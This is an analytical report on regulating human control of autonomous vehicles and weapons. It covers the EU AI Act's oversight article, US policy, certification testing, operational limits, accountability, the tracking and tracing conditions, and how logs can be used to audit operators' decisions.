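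Article 14's strictest requirement applies to software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt the police and border guards. If each person independently missed 60% of false matches, both would miss only 36% of them. The benefit would be much smaller if both were looking at the same blurred photograph, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

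The AI Act hardly applies to weapons because it excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. According to *Recital 24*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lawmakers considered public international law the more appropriate framework. But states have yet to agree on a specific rule for autonomous weapons in international law. The exclusion also depends on how a system is used, so a company that sold the same image-recognition software to an army and a shopping centre could not claim the exclusion for the shopping centre.

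Vehicles come under the Act only indirectly, because the EU approves them under separate laws. For AI in such products, the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies only a few provisions, which do not include Article 14. The provision on the European Commission's *Article 109* page requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes new technical rules for vehicles in which AI is a safety component. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI that only adds convenience or automation. Driving software still qualifies, because its failure would endanger people.

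The instruction to take Article 14 "into account" is weak, because the Commission could consider the article and decide that its existing rules on remote intervention operators are enough. Even for the systems that Article 14 covers directly, the high-risk rules start only on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the leasing industry body Leaseurope.

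### Control during use and control by design

American rules have long combined a human overseer with requirements for the machine. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares American military and road rules as of 2018. It distinguishes direct control, in which a person can act on the machine while it runs, from indirect control or control by design, in which people make the machine reliable beforehand.

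Pentagon policy required testers to show that an autonomous weapon worked as intended. The weapon also had to finish an attack within the time its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for further input. But Firlej and Taeihagh found no guidance on when an operator should override the weapon. They also found that the Pentagon could waive both the testing and the override for an "urgent military operational need", a term the policy did not define, leaving only the legal review compulsory.

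The federal transport department had stopped assuming that a driver would be human, and the states disagreed about what should replace a human driver. Illinois and Connecticut required someone in the driver's seat who was ready to take over, while Florida and Arizona did not. California allowed an empty seat if the company kept a communication link to a remote operator. Firlej and Taeihagh thought California's approach resembled the military one, which relied on a well-designed machine and kept a human as the last resort. But no state required an independent safety assessment, or anything like the eyesight test that human drivers take.

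| | In 2018 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role, US weapons | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The 2023 directive keeps the phrase; a further revision was due by September |
| Exception for urgent need | Waived everything except legal review | The 2023 directive still lets a senior official waive the special review |
| Human role, US roads | Each state decided; California required a remote link | California has separate rules for remote drivers and assistants; there is still no federal standard |
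| Evidence that a vehicle is safe | Mostly voluntary reports to the federal government | California requires a safety case; a bill in Congress would require one nationally |

In 2018 the military appeared to value human control more than the transport department did. That contrast has since weakened. Germany, Britain, Japan and California have written detailed rules for the human operators of driverless vehicles, while The Washington Post reported that American diplomats helped remove a human review of targets from the UN text. Firlej and Taeihagh studied what officials wrote rather than what operators did, so their comparison cannot show which approach made people safer.

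### Testing before use

Mary Cummings, a former fighter pilot writing in Technology and Society, would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification". A senior person would certify that a target is lawful under stated conditions. Engineers would separately have to prove that the weapon identifies such targets better than people do in similar circumstances, obeys the rules of engagement and resists hacking. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, because it compares the ground with a stored map and can hit within metres of its target from over 1,000 miles away. She believes armed forces would have a duty to use a weapon if it ever proved better than people against moving targets too.

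Certification addresses the problem of operators who are too slow to intervene, because the system is checked before use, without time pressure. It does not help when planners give an accurate weapon the wrong target, as they did in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

Certification also depends on tests that nobody fully knows how to design. Cummings wrote in 2019 that engineers could not predict when image-recognition software would misidentify something, and showed how vehicles in unusual positions, such as a school bus on its side, could cause such errors. The software has improved a lot since then, but a high average score still does not show which scenes it will get wrong. Some established standards do not cover this problem. Firlej and Taeihagh point out that ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, covers hardware and software malfunctions but not an algorithm that works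 as designed and still misinterprets a road scene.

Proving that errors are rare takes many tests. If software misidentifies one ambulance in 1,000, the chance that it identifies *n* ambulances in a row correctly is 0.999^*n*, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 3,000. An army that wanted to be 95% confident of an error rate below one in 1,000 would therefore need about 3,000 varied tests without a mistake. By the same reasoning, showing that a robotaxi has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers, takes about 300 million miles without one. Waymo's fleet, at 4 million miles a week, would need 75 weeks to drive that far. The company would probably change the software several times in that time, and each change makes the earlier miles weaker evidence.

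Road regulators can at least collect evidence from ordinary traffic. Armies get less practice, and their enemies adapt, so a weapon that passed its tests may fail a year later against new decoys.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warns in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) that careful testing cannot eliminate accidents in systems that are complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that a failure in one part immediately affects the next. Its examples include Chernobyl and the loss of two space shuttles. The San Francisco blackout was a milder case. Waymo's cars all depended on the same pool of agents, and a regulator who certified one car at a time would have missed the queue for those agents. Tests therefore need to include the whole fleet and its staff. Autonomous weapons that share a sensor or react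 to one another also need to be tested together.

Green proposes testing the person and the machine together. Developers would run laboratory experiments first with ordinary volunteers and then with the professionals who will do the job, and would keep monitoring once the system is in use. A robotaxi company might have to show its remote assistants hundreds of dim pictures of school buses and count their wrong answers before any car relied on the assistants.

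### Limits on place, time and targets

Regulators can also protect people from late interventions by requiring that the machine be kept out of situations where an operator would need to intervene. A robotaxi is already limited to certain areas, speeds and weather conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, add that engineers can change the surroundings. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could be given a lane closed to them.

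The UN drafts include similar limits for weapons. These limits reduce the number of mistakes a weapon can make, but they cannot keep a minibus from driving into the permitted area. Winter objects that the chair's April 2026 text calls for a defined area and timely deactivation without specifying how far an operator must be able to intervene if something goes wrong inside that area.

Limits are easier to enforce on roads than in war. A regulator can check a car's location against a map of the permitted area, which stays fixed. In war, the enemy chooses where to place its rocket launchers, and a commander may widen the search area if the first search finds nothing.

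*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders record their instructions to an autonomous weapon in an "advance control directive" before deploying it. The directive would show who was responsible for the limits it set. A later work with almost the same title, *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), argues that it is paradoxical to buy an autonomous system and then restrict it so that an operator can supervise everything it does. But limits on area or time also restrict the system, so advocates of command still have to decide how much autonomy to give up.

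### Safe stops and enough staff

When a machine is already in trouble and no operator responds, a fallback state can help where limits cannot. It suits vehicles well, provided the vehicle can detect when it is safe to stop or move. Cruise's robotaxi dragged a woman along the road because it tried to pull over with her underneath. In the blackout, the stopped cars were themselves the hazard. A regulator could therefore require a company to show how its fallback works after a collision, in front of an ambulance, and when hundreds of vehicles use it at once.

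A weapon may have no equivalent safe state. The Pentagon's rule that a weapon should break off the engagement or request operator input is easier to apply to an attack on a radar site than to defence against a missile ten seconds away.

Regulators can address operator fatigue and overload with rules on staffing, shifts and training. The evidence on attention supports limiting how long people watch for rare events, and both robotaxi centres and targeting cells could apply such limits. But these rules cannot correct an old database or give an operator more time before a collision. Green cites research showing that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

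Limiting the number of vehicles or targets per person may also be the wrong approach. A company with plenty of staff could still let requests pile up by assigning them badly. A limit on waiting time would address the problem more directly. For example, a rule could require a company to answer 99% of requests from cars in live traffic lanes within 20 seconds, even during a power cut, and to withdraw cars if it cannot. An army could also set a minimum review for each type of target and slow its strikes when it has too few reviewers, but commanders in a fast war would be under heavy pressure to ignore such a rule.

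### Making an organisation answer

Green mainly proposes moving responsibility from the human overseer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish evidence that it was suitable and that people could oversee it, then get approval from the public or an elected body. Britain similarly places responsibility on the licensed company that operates driverless vehicles, although a regulator grants the licence, rather than the public or an elected body.

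This prevents a company from building a poor system and leaving a low-paid assistant to take the blame. It also gives managers a reason to fund the other safeguards. But it may not prevent the first accident, as UNIDIR notes that serious accidents happen even in organisations with robust accountability procedures.

Responsibility is harder to enforce on an army, because the government that bought the weapon usually also investigates the strike. Publishing a full justification for a new weapon might also help an enemy defeat it. Parliamentary committees could review the justification in private, a weaker check than Green's public process but a stronger one than leaving everything to the defence ministry. Cummings would also put pressure on suppliers by ending American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

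### Tracking and tracing

All these safeguards could be in place without anyone having the kind of control that would justify holding them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for such control, which they adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

The *tracking* condition requires the system, including its operators, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that matter to those reasons, so that its behaviour would change if those facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background. Its answers were right, but it was tracking the wrong feature and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

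The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects. It fails if the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody then has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. The condition is meant to prevent accidents as well as settle blame, because a person with both has a reason to act before an accident happens.

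The Waymo car in Austin met the tracking condition at first. It stopped for the school bus, as the reason for the law (children may be crossing) required. Then the agent gave a wrong answer and the car drove on, although the bus's lights and stop arms had not changed, so the car and agent together failed the condition. The tracing condition would require someone at Waymo to know that one wrong answer could send a car past a bus, and to accept responsibility for that arrangement. The agent may know little about how the car uses an answer, and an engineer may regard the answer as the agent's responsibility. A safety manager with authority over both could take on this role.

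The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado failed the tracking condition more plainly. Its computer matched the aircraft's flight path to criteria for anti-radiation missiles, much as the other software matched snow to wolves. A friendly aircraft on a similar path produced the same symbol as an enemy missile. The crew could have vetoed the shot, but they had almost no way to recognize the difference and respond to it. It is also doubtful that the battery met the tracing condition. Hawley, the psychologist who had warned about the automatic mode in 1992, understood the danger but did not control the Army's decisions, while the crew who could fire had learned to trust the system.

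Both conditions are open to interpretation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that whose reasons count and how reliable the response must be depend on the setting. They also accept that control does not make an action right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is fully in control of it. Regulators would therefore still need ordinary safety and humanitarian rules, but they can turn the conditions into practical checks. Testers could switch off a bus's flashing lights, change nothing else, and see whether a driverless car behaves differently. Inspectors could ask a company to name the person who understands a known weakness and has the power to ground the fleet.

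### Checking a robotaxi company

The most familiar check is a data recorder. Firlej and Taeihagh found that by 2018 states such as California already required one that stored the driving system's status and the car's speed, direction and location before a crash. That is enough to establish whether software was driving. To examine a remote assistant's mistake, investigators also need the question the car sent, the image on the assistant's screen, the answer, the time of each, and what the car did next. They need the image from the screen, not just the camera's original, because the assistant may have seen a compressed or delayed version.

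Regulators also need the original files. California's dispute with Cruise was partly about whether officials, watching over a bad connection, had seen the whole video. If the company had been required to hand over the complete recording within a day, what its staff chose to point out would have mattered much less.

Crash reports miss the near misses. Six vehicles passed the school bus in Austin without hurting anyone, so a system that counted only injuries would have recorded nothing. Reports on remote interventions could fill this gap, but the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned would not disclose how often their staff intervene. A regulator could answer their objection about inconsistent counting by defining a few figures for everyone:

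- requests on which a car waited for a person, per 1,000 miles
- the longest waits, as well as the average
- answers that later proved wrong
- advice that the car rejected

A company could improve the first figure by programming its cars to ask less often and take more risks. Regulators should therefore consider it alongside traffic violations and crashes, and not reward a low number of requests by itself.

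Audits of remote centres could test whether the agents' answers are correct. The certification company that visited Waymo's site confirmed that the work fitted an industry definition of remote assistance, which does not show how often the agents are right. An auditor could draw requests at random, show the same pictures to a second qualified person who has not seen the first answer, and investigate every disagreement. If 1% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.99^300). Because most requests are probably harmless, the auditor should examine a larger share of those that involve school buses, emergency vehicles and people in the road.

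### Checking a weapon

Nobody can audit a foreign army in this way. Armed forces keep their rules of engagement secret, as Firlej and Taeihagh found when they looked for the American ones. Armed forces also have good reason to hide what their sensors can and cannot recognise. In the United States, the Pentagon itself conducts the legal review of its new weapons.

Software makes the problem worse. An inspector can count missile launchers, but two identical drones may differ only in whether the program waits for a person to press "approve". A government could demonstrate the version that requires approval and install the other the next day. Patriot does not need new software, because its crew can switch it from semi-automatic to automatic mode.

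Regulators could define a weapon by what it can do, as the chair of the UN talks did. An inspector would then only need to check whether the weapon has an automatic mode, not whether anyone used it. But if the software for that mode could be installed in an hour, it might be absent on the day of the inspection. A rule that covered every weapon capable of receiving the software would avoid this problem, but it would apply to a large share of modern weapons.

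Checking individual strikes afterwards may be more realistic. An army could store a sealed record of each attack and give an outside body only its *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from the file and that does not reveal its contents. If investigators later examined a disputed strike, they could recalculate the code, which would be different if anyone had altered the record. This would protect most secrets, but it would not show whether the army had logged every strike or whether the records were accurate when it deposited the codes. If jamming cuts contact with a drone before it explodes, the most important part of the record may be destroyed with it.

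A national authority has more power than a foreign inspector. It can require approval for any software update that removes a human step or shortens the time for it, just as it would for a new warhead, and it can check the installed version without warning. An exemption for urgent updates would be most tempting in wartime, when approval matters most.

### What can a log prove about a decision?

A log can show which picture was on the screen, how long it was there, what the operator opened and which button the operator pressed. A camera can also record where the operator was looking. Neither shows what the operator thought. An operator may look at a target for 20 seconds while thinking about something else, or approve it in two seconds after studying the site all week.

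Logs are better evidence that an operator did not exercise judgement than that they did. After the Tempe crash, for example, records from the car's tablet contradicted Rafaela Vasquez's first account. If a log shows that a reviewer in a targeting cell never opened the older satellite images of a building, the reviewer cannot have compared them with the new ones during that review. If someone approved 60 targets at five seconds each, an investigator can conclude from the timing alone that they did not weigh the expected civilian harm each time.

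Regulators could require operators to give written reasons for their decisions, but operators under pressure would soon paste in the same sentence each time. Green mentions that some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overriding software. Such a rule may encourage automation bias, because it makes accepting the software's output less work than overriding it. Requiring a reason in both cases would remove that difference.

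A more promising method is to ask people for their own preliminary decision before they see the software's. Green cites experiments in which this improved results. A remote assistant would say whether the bus's lights were flashing before seeing the car's assessment, and an analyst would classify a building before seeing its label in the database. The log would then contain two separate judgements, so an auditor could see how often the person noticed something the machine had missed and how often the person gave way when the machine was wrong. This takes too long for the crew of a ship under missile attack, but most decisions about buildings and stopped robotaxis allow enough time.
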